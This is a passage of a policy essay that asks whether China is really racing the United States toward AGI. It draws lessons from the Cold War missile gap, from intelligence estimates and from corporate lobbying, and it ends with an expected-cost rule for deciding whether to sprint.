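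Public money is also substantial. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-controlled Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of support for AI. The bank spread the money over five years and across the whole industry, so it comes to about 200 billion yuan a year. Belfield's measure of a sprint, 0.4 per cent of GDP, would be roughly 540 billion yuan a year in China. The bank's support and Alibaba's 127 billion a year together reach only about three-fifths of that, and the money is not concentrated on a single project. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, well over 0.4 per cent of American GDP, without a national programme, so heavy spending is a weak sign of a sprint in either country.

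Chinese scientists also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. The dominant view in Washington and San Francisco is that larger language models with more computing power will get there. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital.

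CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* gives a less reassuring example. It reports that Wuhan is testing an alternative route to AGI, proposed by Beijing scientists by 2021, in which large models work together with agents that learn from their surroundings. The government plans to extend it nationwide. Such a programme might hardly show up on a map of data centres, and most foreigners would take it for another smart-city project. This is a good reason not to judge Chinese intentions only by whether China copies the American method. But the project is still a pilot, and a city may say it is pursuing AGI mainly to get funds from Beijing.

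### Hsu's report and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "fiction"

The best-known private report on China's intentions is Steve Hsu's finding in 2024 that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. According to Gwern's summary, Hsu explained this by describing Chinese science as a "mafia" that rewards safe, easily cited work and discourages daring leaps, though he thought it could do superb follow-up work when the government gave it a clear objective. In the same summary, the Chinese expected to let the Americans take the risk and then undercut them on price, as the Chinese carmaker BYD has done to Tesla.

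Hsu has a record of talking up Chinese science, so his account is unlikely to be wishful thinking, but part of it soon became outdated. A few months after he found nobody willing to risk a billion dollars on one training run, Alibaba announced a budget more than fifty times as large, though that money was for many purposes. His description of the government has held up better than his description of the companies.

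Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, made the academic version of the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke presented the evidence to a wider audience in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it isn't clear that they want it. In their account, the race that does exist is between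 American companies.

His claim is narrower than his title suggests. It concerns a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance, and he and Loke accept that the two countries will compete in AI. Rendall and colleagues put a similar judgement more cautiously in October 2026, writing that China is not "obviously" talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States, "at any rate in public". They also note that the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared on the same scale. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they did not think a race was under way.

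These judgements are less independent than their number suggests. In support of their view, Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, Garrison Lovely's article, and a second paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three others. Much of Transformer's article is based on that second paper. All these writers are probably right about the Chinese government, but a reader who treats their judgements as independent evidence will be too confident.

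People who reject Ó hÉigeartaigh's view dispute both his evidence and its relevance. One reader of Lovely's article thought that old public documents were almost no evidence of Beijing's current private policy, and that China might start racing in response to the American push. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, has described China's AI efforts as "centralized and regimented and entirely focused on a larger agenda". That description fits the Party's ambitions better than the industry, where Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several others compete for customers and chips. Founders such as Liang and Wu are a more serious problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because a company can pursue superintelligence without being told to by the state.

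In April 2025 ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had led to more meetings between leaders and companies and more promises of money, but most of the enthusiasm had gone into adding DeepSeek to existing products, from WeChat to air conditioners. The article also criticized the question itself, because startup founders, officials and investors want different things.

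Several people who disagree about policy think Beijing's intentions could change quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in December 2025 that China didn't seem to him convinced about AGI, but that it might become convinced and that latecomers pay more to catch up. Aschenbrenner had also feared that China would become convinced. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year or two ahead, when other countries could see that it was possible and would start racing themselves. The belief that China isn't racing may therefore be a reason either to avoid provoking Beijing or to build a lead while it isn't racing.

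### The comforting kind of mirror-imaging

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also argue that China takes AI risk seriously and has a "strong appetite" for cooperation. In 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan considered this the clearest sign yet that safety concerns had reached the Party's top leaders. In February 2025 Chinese scientists and officials launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, and in July Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance.

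These are real steps, but an American can easily read too much into them. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". When a Party document calls for AI *anquan*, it may mean stopping a model from escaping human control, from leaking state secrets or from criticizing the Party. The title of the Trivium China article about OpenRouter and open models describes Beijing as rejecting America's version of AI risk. Anyone who hopes that a shared fear of losing control of AI will lead to an agreement needs to check whether Beijing has that fear, as the CIA needed to check whether Moscow accepted mutual deterrence. Li may have it, but a government could also want an agreement because it is behind and wants the country that is ahead to slow down.

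Treating Chinese AI as merely commercial is a different mistake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, the leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors in mid-2026 that the government was not pressuring them to close their models. But public reports at the time suggested that Beijing was considering limits on exports of China's most advanced models. A government that thought of AI as just another industry would probably not discourage such travel or consider such limits. Beijing seems to regard AI as strategically important without believing that the race has a finish line.

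Chinese observers can make the same mistakes about the United States. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, made life hard for Chinese people who wanted safety rules. A Chinese official may see these statements as proof of a national AGI programme. But Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it was not consistently racing either.

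### Signs of a crash programme

Heuer thought analysts should judge evidence by whether it favours one explanation over another. Subsidies, grand plans and speeches about AI do little to show whether China has a national AGI programme, because Beijing would also produce them under ordinary industrial policy, as it has for electric cars and solar panels. The table lists signs that would help to tell the two apart.

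| Sign | What had come to light by December 2026 | How much it would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Officials take chips from companies and pool them in one or a few projects | Nothing; Transformer found no concerted move to centralize computing power | A great deal |
| The state merges or takes over the leading developers | Nothing; nationalization was a scenario that commentators discussed | A great deal |
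| Leading researchers stop publishing and the best models become secret | Not in general; most leading companies still published their models, though Beijing was reportedly considering export limits | A good deal, if it happened across the industry |
| Beijing buys every advanced chip it can | The opposite, in the case of the H200 | A good deal |
| Leaders set a date and a definition for AGI | No; the Five-Year Plan promises only to explore paths to it | Something, though a secret programme might have no public goal |
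| Officials restrict researchers' travel | Advice to avoid the United States | Little, since fear of leaks or arrests would explain it |
| Public money for AI rises sharply | Yes, spread over many companies and uses | Little |

ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded in July 2026 after Xi gave his biggest speech on AI so far, considered three futures for Chinese AI, the most extreme of which was full nationalization. Xi had mentioned a court debate of 81 BC about the state's monopolies on salt and iron, which would suit a government thinking about how much of an industry to own. But he also promised to support open-source AI, and a state that meant to hide its best models would be unlikely to make that promise in its main speech on AI.

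How much reassurance the missing signs offer depends on whether a programme could exist without producing them. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that China has a secret national AGI programme, which is odds of 1 to 4. The rule for revising the odds is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing no signs if there is a programme ÷ chance of seeing no signs if there isn't)

If there is no programme, the chance of seeing no signs of one is close to 1. An analyst who starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that a programme exists, and then sees no signs, should therefore lower it to about 5 per cent if a real programme would escape notice one time in five. If a real programme would escape notice nine times in ten, the suspicion should fall only to about 18 per cent. In 1958 the United States Intelligence Board held that the early stages of a large Soviet missile programme would have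 been invisible. On that assumption, the lack of evidence gave it almost no reason to think such a programme less likely.

A large AGI programme of the American kind would be hard to hide in China today. The country is short of advanced chips, and outsiders estimate how many it makes, buys and rents. If the state took a large share, companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot would have fewer, and their new models would probably arrive late or disappoint. Zhipu did delay releases for lack of chips in late 2026, but stricter American rules on renting chips are enough to explain that. For a programme already under way, the one-in-five figure therefore seems closer to the truth than nine in ten. Neither figure applies to a decision that Xi has taken but not yet carried out, which might leave no trace for months.

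The list also assumes that a Chinese programme would resemble an American one. If Beijing pursued AGI through robots and agents in its cities, the sign would be a central body that pooled what they learned to train one system. Ordinary industrial policy would leave the data with the cities and companies that produced it, as the big Chinese apps keep theirs now. The planned extension of the Wuhan trial is therefore worth watching, as are any limits on exporting models. Export limits alone could be meant only to protect Chinese companies from copying, and American companies want the same protection. But if Chinese researchers also stopped publishing and chips began to disappear from the companies using them, commercial motives would no longer explain these changes.

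## Who gains from the claim of a gap

Most Americans can't judge Beijing's intentions for themselves, so they depend on officials, companies and writers who claim to know, some of whom would gain from an alarming answer. Critics say people believed in the missile gap partly because it was useful. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, describe how groups have exaggerated foreign threats because they had privileged access to information and their own reasons to want a more competitive policy. Air Force intelligence had both the access and such reasons in 1960.

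### What a Soviet launcher was worth

The Air Force's doctrine tied its budget to the size of the Soviet force. Early in Kennedy's presidency, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* explained that Air Force supporters wanted a "counterforce" able to destroy the enemy's military as well as its cities. Every missile the Soviets added therefore required more American ones. A force that can hide and is meant only to retaliate against cities does not have to grow this way, because the number of cities stays the same.

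In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 launchers by mid-1963, while the Army and the Navy expected 200. Suppose a planner wanted two American missiles for each Soviet launcher. The planner would ask for 1,400 missiles using the Air Force's figure and 400 using the Army and Navy's. In 1959, Time's *Atlas at the Gap* reported a proposal to buy 200 more Atlas ICBMs for about $2.5 billion over four years, or about $12.5 million each. At that price, the extra 1,000 missiles would cost about $12.5 billion.

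The Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates of the Soviet ICBM force, which fits its interests. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, although they could also have gained from high ones. The Navy was building submarines that could hide their missiles from a Soviet attack, and the Army was developing a missile to shoot down ICBMs. A large Soviet ICBM force would have strengthened the case for funding both.

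Neither the State Department nor the CIA had missiles to buy, yet the State Department favoured a figure of between 400 and 700, and Allen Dulles of the CIA chose 400. Budget interests may explain why the Air Force was the most wrong, but not why almost everyone in Washington was wrong. British analysts, who worked from much the same raw intelligence, estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately because their assumptions about it happened to be better. They did poorly on the shorter-range missiles, so their success doesn't show that they were better at estimating in general.

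Eisenhower's officials had a reason to deny the gap, since they were defending a smaller missile programme. According to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, the service chiefs endorsed the president's defence budget in early 1959, with mild regrets that reflected their own services' needs. The Air Force wanted to replace its old bombers faster, the Navy wanted more ships, and the Army wanted newer weapons. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, insisted that there was no missile gap, but changed his testimony within days. The administration then argued that bombers, aircraft carriers, submarines and a small number of ICBMs would be enough until the gap closed around 1964. Officials probably believed there was a gap, since admitting it hurt their case.

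### Symington, Kennedy and the voters

The Democrats stood to gain from claiming a gap. Three of their 1960 presidential contenders, Senators Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy, campaigned on it (Burkee 2004). Symington had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, the service that produced the highest estimates. By 1960, 47 per cent of Americans thought the Russians were ahead in missile and rocket production.

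Kennedy's most powerful campaign line, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, was that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival". But the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* also quotes him wanting to avoid "the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers", which he thought were largely differences of degree. He might have said this because he believed in a gap but not in any particular number, or because he doubted the gap and wanted cover.

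People argued about Kennedy's sincerity almost as soon as the gap disappeared. *Where the Missile Gap Went*, a press article from the time, quotes a New York Times editorial accusing the same forces that had promoted the bomber gap of inventing the missile gap. It also quotes a columnist who claimed that Kennedy had mentioned the gap only sparingly, and calls that claim an unusual rewriting of history.

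During the campaign, Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles, and the gap came up. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day suggests comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefing. That would be a better test of whether he believed in the gap than his anger in February 1961, when he read in the newspaper that his own Pentagon had found none. Any president would have been angry at that headline, even one who had never believed in the gap.

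Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, takes the harsher view that Kennedy's administration kept the myth alive to justify a large military build-up. Within months of the inauguration, Congress approved two additional appropriations that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because in June 1961 the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. But the United States did not slow its ICBM programme after the September estimate removed that justification. Kennedy probably believed in some kind of gap in 1960 and also wanted a bigger force for other reasons, which made the gap a convenient argument.

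### The China argument in Washington

An article in Transformer traces how American technology companies have used the race with China since it became a common theme in 2017. It draws on an academic paper, *When the chips are down*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released in April 2026. The table gives the article's main examples.

| Date | Who made the argument | The claim about China | What they wanted |
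|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Restrictions would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website that the investors Andreessen Horowitz paid for | California's bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests before release |
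| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | America risked losing "the AI War" | A five-point government plan |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, which Meta funds | A "patchwork" of state AI laws would let China surge ahead | An end to separate state laws |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising on the AI Action Plan | More than 30 mentions of China, with one in every proposal | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
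| August 2025 | A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would give China "global AI superiority" | Victory for candidates who favour the industry |

Zuckerberg was testifying about Cambridge Analytica, a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. China had little to do with it, and two years earlier he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. But his warning was a prediction, and he may have believed it. Altman's case is the most serious because he asserted as fact that China had a secret programme, and he did so to people whose job was to check such claims. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Steve Hsu found no such programme seven years later.

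Wang's company, Scale AI, sold AI services to the Pentagon, which had awarded it a $249 million contract in 2022. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and Palantir, another contractor, were pressing the China argument. Their lobbying may have contributed to the increase, but the military had other reasons to ask for more money, since it had just seen AI improve very quickly.

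The argument is popular because it persuades policymakers. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen says that when he mentions China to policymakers who favour regulating AI, they switch to wanting American companies to succeed and beat the Chinese. Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Someone who wants less regulation therefore has a reason to bring up China whether or not he is worried about it.

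*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. They linked light regulation to American values, and several senators then did the same. One chief executive warned the senators against adopting China's regulations, which framed regulation as imitating Beijing. The study doesn't show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind, since the senators may already have held the same view.

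The argument does not always favour deregulation, either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that both parties want to keep China from dominating AI, but Democrats argue that well-designed rules can help American innovation. Others cite China to support military contracts, export controls or copyright exemptions. Because the argument can support so many policies, a company that makes it reveals more about what it wants than about China.

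### Lehane's "compute gap"

Chris Lehane gave his "compute gap" speech in Washington on 13 November 2024, six days before the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project. Garrison Lovely took the phrase as an echo of the missile gap. The transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), shows a looser parallel than his article suggests. Lehane spoke of a "looming" gap but said that "today the U.S. is winning but that lead is not guaranteed". He used "compute gap" to mean a way of measuring which country was ahead. OpenAI's blueprint (2024), published the same day, likewise proposed to extend the "current US lead".

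The speech resembles the missile gap more closely in moving from a rival's resources to a request for money. Lehane said that China was spending heavily on chips, adding a great deal of energy and collecting data as only an authoritarian state can. He estimated that American AI would need almost 50 gigawatts of power by 2030. He then asked for special zones with faster approval for data centres, new transmission lines, more nuclear power and a government commitment to buy computing power, which would reassure investors. He also promised jobs, including 17,000 in construction for one large cluster of data centres.

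In an interview with the Brunswick Social Value Review (2025), Lehane put the American lead at "somewhere between a six-month and three-year advantage". That range is so wide that very little could prove him wrong. A six-month lead and a three-year lead call for different policies, but OpenAI asked for more infrastructure in either case.

By September 2025 OpenAI had found a measure on which China was ahead. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. Unlike the missile gap, the electricity gap is real, and American companies may well run short of power. But as long as China is short of chips, the figure is a better argument for building American power stations than for expecting China to win.

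### Interests that point the other way

Nvidia is a strange case for the view that companies simply exaggerate the Chinese threat to make money. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "just nanoseconds behind the US", which is more alarming than almost anything in the table. 80,000 Hours reports that his remedy is to sell China more Nvidia chips, so that its developers keep using American technology. NUS BizBeat's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang became a US-China middleman and changed everything* puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chips at more than 80 per cent, so no company would gain more from that policy.

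If China has almost caught up despite the export controls, as Huang claims, the controls are costing American companies sales for little benefit. Tests don't support his premise, since they put Chinese models months behind, but he could be right that the controls push China to build its own chips faster. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but wants American technology to spread abroad. Amodei, who spoke at the same event as Su, said of chip sales to China, "It is mortgaging our future as a country". His position also suits his company, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers.

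David Sacks is harder to classify. He said that "every month counts" in the race, yet as White House AI czar he pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. According to 80,000 Hours, the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his position, though the waivers came from the White House's own lawyers. He also argues, on grounds that don't depend on his investments, that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. That makes sense if winning means market share, but much less sense if the race is a matter of months, because the chips would help China catch up.

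Anthropic does not fit the usual complaint that AI companies invoke China only to keep regulators away, either. A company doing that would have no reason to ask the whole industry to slow down, as Amodei did in September 2026, because slowing down would delay the models it sells. The request wasn't pure self-sacrifice, since rules that bound every American company would keep any of them from overtaking Anthropic while it waited. But his willingness to accept a delay makes his stated beliefs more credible than if he had only asked for favours.

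### What a motive proves

The Army and the Navy had reasons to resist spending on Air Force missiles, but their dissenting estimates were the most accurate in Washington, and dismissing them as self-interested would have been a mistake. A claim from someone with a stake in it is weak evidence because he might make it whether or not it was true. For the same reason, his making it is not evidence that it is false. If Lehane would have warned about China in any case, his warning should barely change a listener's opinion, and the listener has to look for other evidence.

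Critics of the race also have interests. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular technology. It urges campaigns against data centres to use this critique. It gives good evidence that the public dislikes AI, including a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent opposed data centres in their area. But that isn't evidence about what Chinese models can do, and the piece doesn't discuss their test scores.

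Transformer is more careful. It concedes that some advocates of the race are "true believers" with legitimate concerns, and it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which the article counts among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Its money has therefore supported both promoters and critics of the race narrative, so a reader could not have predicted either group's conclusions from the funder alone.

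Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it can be to separate financial interest from belief. Soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, he started an investment fund that mainly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, and is now reported to manage more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people accept his view, but he also put money behind it, which he would have been less likely to do if he didn't believe it.

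### Checking interested claims

The Cold War system let people with a stake in the result contribute to intelligence estimates, but made them write down their numbers beside everyone else's. Each service's intelligence chief could put a signed footnote on the first pages of an estimate, where a president would see it. The CIA, which bought no missiles, prepared the main text. These arrangements produced a record of who had been right, but new satellite photographs settled the argument. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, credits technology with resolving the missile gap. The government owned the satellite, and its pictures did not depend on what the Air Force wanted to find.

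An internal CIA history (1975) describes the Hyland panel, a group of outside experts whom Dulles asked to review the evidence on Soviet ICBMs. Its members included a Hughes Aircraft executive and the generals and admiral who ran the Air Force, Army and Navy missile programmes. They were among the country's leading experts on building missiles, but the panel was a weaker check than it looked because their programmes had much to gain from a Soviet threat. The officers came from rival services, though, so they might have caught one another's exaggerations.

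The National Security Commission on AI had the same problem. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Transformer describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". In 2021 it told Congress that China's progress should concern all Americans, and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Without such people, the commission would have lacked much of the country's knowledge of AI. A better remedy would be to include experts who would lose from the recommendation, and to publish their dissents alongside the report.

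AI capability can already be checked independently, somewhat as satellites made it possible to check the number of Soviet missiles. CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI don't sell models, and their tests have contradicted both Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds" behind and the claims that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead.

Claims about intent have much weaker checks. Reuters printed no dissent beside Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI. A public estimate of Beijing's plans could include each agency's disagreements without revealing sources. The State Department has since published the estimates of Soviet missiles with some passages blacked out, and the disagreements are still easy to follow.

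Snyder's conditions fit AI companies best on distillation. American laboratories have no special knowledge of Beijing's plans, and anyone can test most Chinese models, but only Anthropic can see its own records of who used Claude and for what. Its reports of copying by Chinese companies support tighter export controls and action against its competitors. The FBI and two other agencies have made similar accusations, but these are independent confirmation only if the agencies gathered their own evidence. CAISI could ask to examine a sample of Anthropic's records.

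## Which mistake would cost more

Independent tests and published dissents could narrow the disagreement about China, but officials would still have to act under some doubt. They could race against a rival that isn't racing or hold back against one that is, and American governments have made both mistakes before.

### Sprints against absent rivals

The physicists who wanted an atomic bomb had good reason to fear a German one. Roosevelt approved the project on 9 October 1941, eight months before Hitler decided against a bomb, so no spy could yet have reported that decision. Christian Ruhl, replying to *Are you really in a race?*, thought the Americans were right to start, given their uncertainty, because a murderous totalitarian regime might have built a bomb first. Belfield agreed that starting was defensible.

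It is harder to defend what happened once they knew more. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so by Belfield's account, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. That November an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The project went on, now aimed at Japan. One of Belfield's readers also concluded from this that people who have invested heavily in a project are much less likely to abandon it when its original reason disappears.

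Belfield guesses that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. If they had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, he thinks, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control them. Nobody can check that, but the American project clearly helped the Soviet one, because Soviet spies stole enough of its work for Moscow to test a bomb in 1949. Secrecy also exposed the project, because in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Belfield now recommends watching for the same silence among AI researchers.

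The US missile build-up also continued after the belief in a missile gap collapsed in September 1961. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at that time and 1,054 by 1967, when it also had 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech in San Francisco that year, Robert McNamara conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He described the missiles as insurance against a force that Soviet industry could have built. *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), by the Australian strategic scholar Desmond Ball, attributes the total largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. Neither insurance nor bargaining required an actual gap, which helps to explain why the build-up continued.

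Historians disagree about how much this affected Soviet policy. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of RAND argued in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966) that Khrushchev had used imaginary missiles to press his demands over Berlin, and that he needed a substitute once Washington exposed the bluff. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin six days after Roswell Gilpatric's speech, but the confrontation grew out of a dispute over American officials' right to enter East Berlin, so the speech was at most part of the background.

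The link to Cuba is stronger. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he put missiles there in 1962 to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to even up the balance of power. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), stresses the defence of Cuba, while Raymond Garthoff gives more weight to the missile balance. The planned deployment would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could hit the United States, which would have appealed to a leader who was falling further behind. So the American build-up probably contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

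After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs. Moscow probably would have wanted several hundred missiles even without the American sprint, so the sprint explains the size and speed of the build-up better than it explains the decision to build.

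### Misplaced confidence

American agencies also made the opposite mistake of underestimating Soviet progress. Long after the estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, forecasts still put the date too late. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August. The CIA repeated its forecast on 20 September, after an American aircraft had picked up the fallout.

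President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb four months later. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists had opposed it, and Belfield counts this as another sprint that scientists could have refused to join. But the Soviets were already working on their own bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, holding back would not have prevented that race.

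Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who had done most to publicize the danger to American bombers in the 1950s, made the broadest case that Americans underestimate their rivals. His 1974 *Foreign Policy* article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962 with what the Soviets later deployed. Usually even the top of the predicted range was too low. McNamara, one of those secretaries, had said in 1965 that Moscow had stopped competing. Wohlstetter was arguing against the common belief that the Pentagon always exaggerates and so drives both countries to build more.

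His critics objected that a count beginning in 1962 leaves out the missile gap, the largest overestimate. They also thought launchers were too narrow a measure. In the same years American officials had overestimated Soviet missile defences and developed missiles with several warheads partly to get through them. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Apes on a Treadmill* (1975) that the two countries were still copying each other and that the United States should try restraint and see whether Moscow followed.

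Wohlstetter's numbers show that American forecasts didn't always err towards alarm, but not that they usually err towards complacency. The agencies were too relaxed about Soviet weapons in 1949, too alarmed from 1955 to 1961 and too relaxed again in the 1960s. They later made both mistakes about Iraq. In 1991 inspectors found that it had come much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had thought, and in 2002 the agencies wrongly judged that it was rebuilding its weapons programmes. Analysts who have just missed a threat may overestimate the next one.

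The Soviet biological weapons programme involved both mistakes. The Soviets raced against an American programme that Nixon had already ended, and Western governments had little idea how large the Soviet programme was until one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Belfield thinks the Soviet programme lasted partly because the officials and institutes that depended on it lobbied for it and shaped how Soviet leaders saw the threat.

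The United States seems to have suffered little from its misplaced confidence in most of these cases. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States. By the time Soviet ICBMs outnumbered American ones, around 1970, the United States had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a first strike. Its misjudgments mattered less because it could still retaliate. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive doubt that this protection would last, because they think an AI far ahead of its rivals might find the submarines or disable the missiles. How much harm would come from underestimating China depends heavily on whether they are right.

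### A rule for choosing

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is racing. Let *S* be the cost of a needless sprint, and *C* the cost of failing to sprint against a real one. Someone who sprints makes a mistake if the rival isn't racing, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*. Someone who holds back makes a mistake if the rival is racing, at an expected cost of *p* × *C*. Sprinting is better only if *p* × *C* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *S*, which rearranges to:

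sprint only if *p* > *S* / (*S* + *C*)

If the two mistakes would do equal harm, sprinting is justified only if the rival is more likely than not to be racing. If failing to sprint would do three times as much harm as sprinting needlessly, a probability above 25 per cent is enough. If the probability is only 10 per cent, failing to sprint would have to do more than nine times as much harm.

This explains how people who agree about China can disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner, who fears permanent authoritarian rule, would set *C* very high and could support a sprint even on a slight suspicion that China is racing. But anyone who also fears losing control of AI has to set *S* high, because a rushed system could harm the country that built it along with everyone else.

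In this illustration, losing control of AI and permanent domination by Beijing each count as a loss of 100. If a sprint adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing control, a needless sprint has an expected loss of 5. If failing to sprint against a real racer adds 30 points to the chance of domination but avoids those 5 points of accident risk, that mistake has an expected loss of 25. Sprinting is then the better choice if the chance that China is racing is above 5 / 30, or about 17 per cent. If a sprint adds 15 points of accident risk, each mistake has an expected loss of 15 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. So a moderate disagreement about safety can matter as much as a large one about Chinese intentions.

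By this rule, the Americans were right to start the bomb project in 1941, when a German bomb was a real possibility and would have been a catastrophe. By the end of 1944, *p* was close to zero, and fear of Germany no longer justified the project. Likewise, fear of a missile gap no longer justified the missile build-up after September 1961.

### What the rule assumes

The rule is only as good as its estimate of *C*, and it is easy to make that estimate too large. *C* is not the whole harm of losing a race. It is the part that a sprint would have prevented, minus the cost of the sprint itself. Call the whole harm *L* and the share that a sprint would prevent *q*. Then *C* = *qL* − *S*, and the rule becomes:

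sprint only if *p* > *S* / (*qL*)

If *p* is 10 per cent, a sprint that was certain to work would be worth it if *L* were more than ten times *S*. If the sprint prevented only half of the harm, *L* would have to be more than twenty times *S*. In AI there is particular reason to doubt that *q* is close to one because, as Arbel and Tokson object, an American sprint would also help Chinese developers advance.

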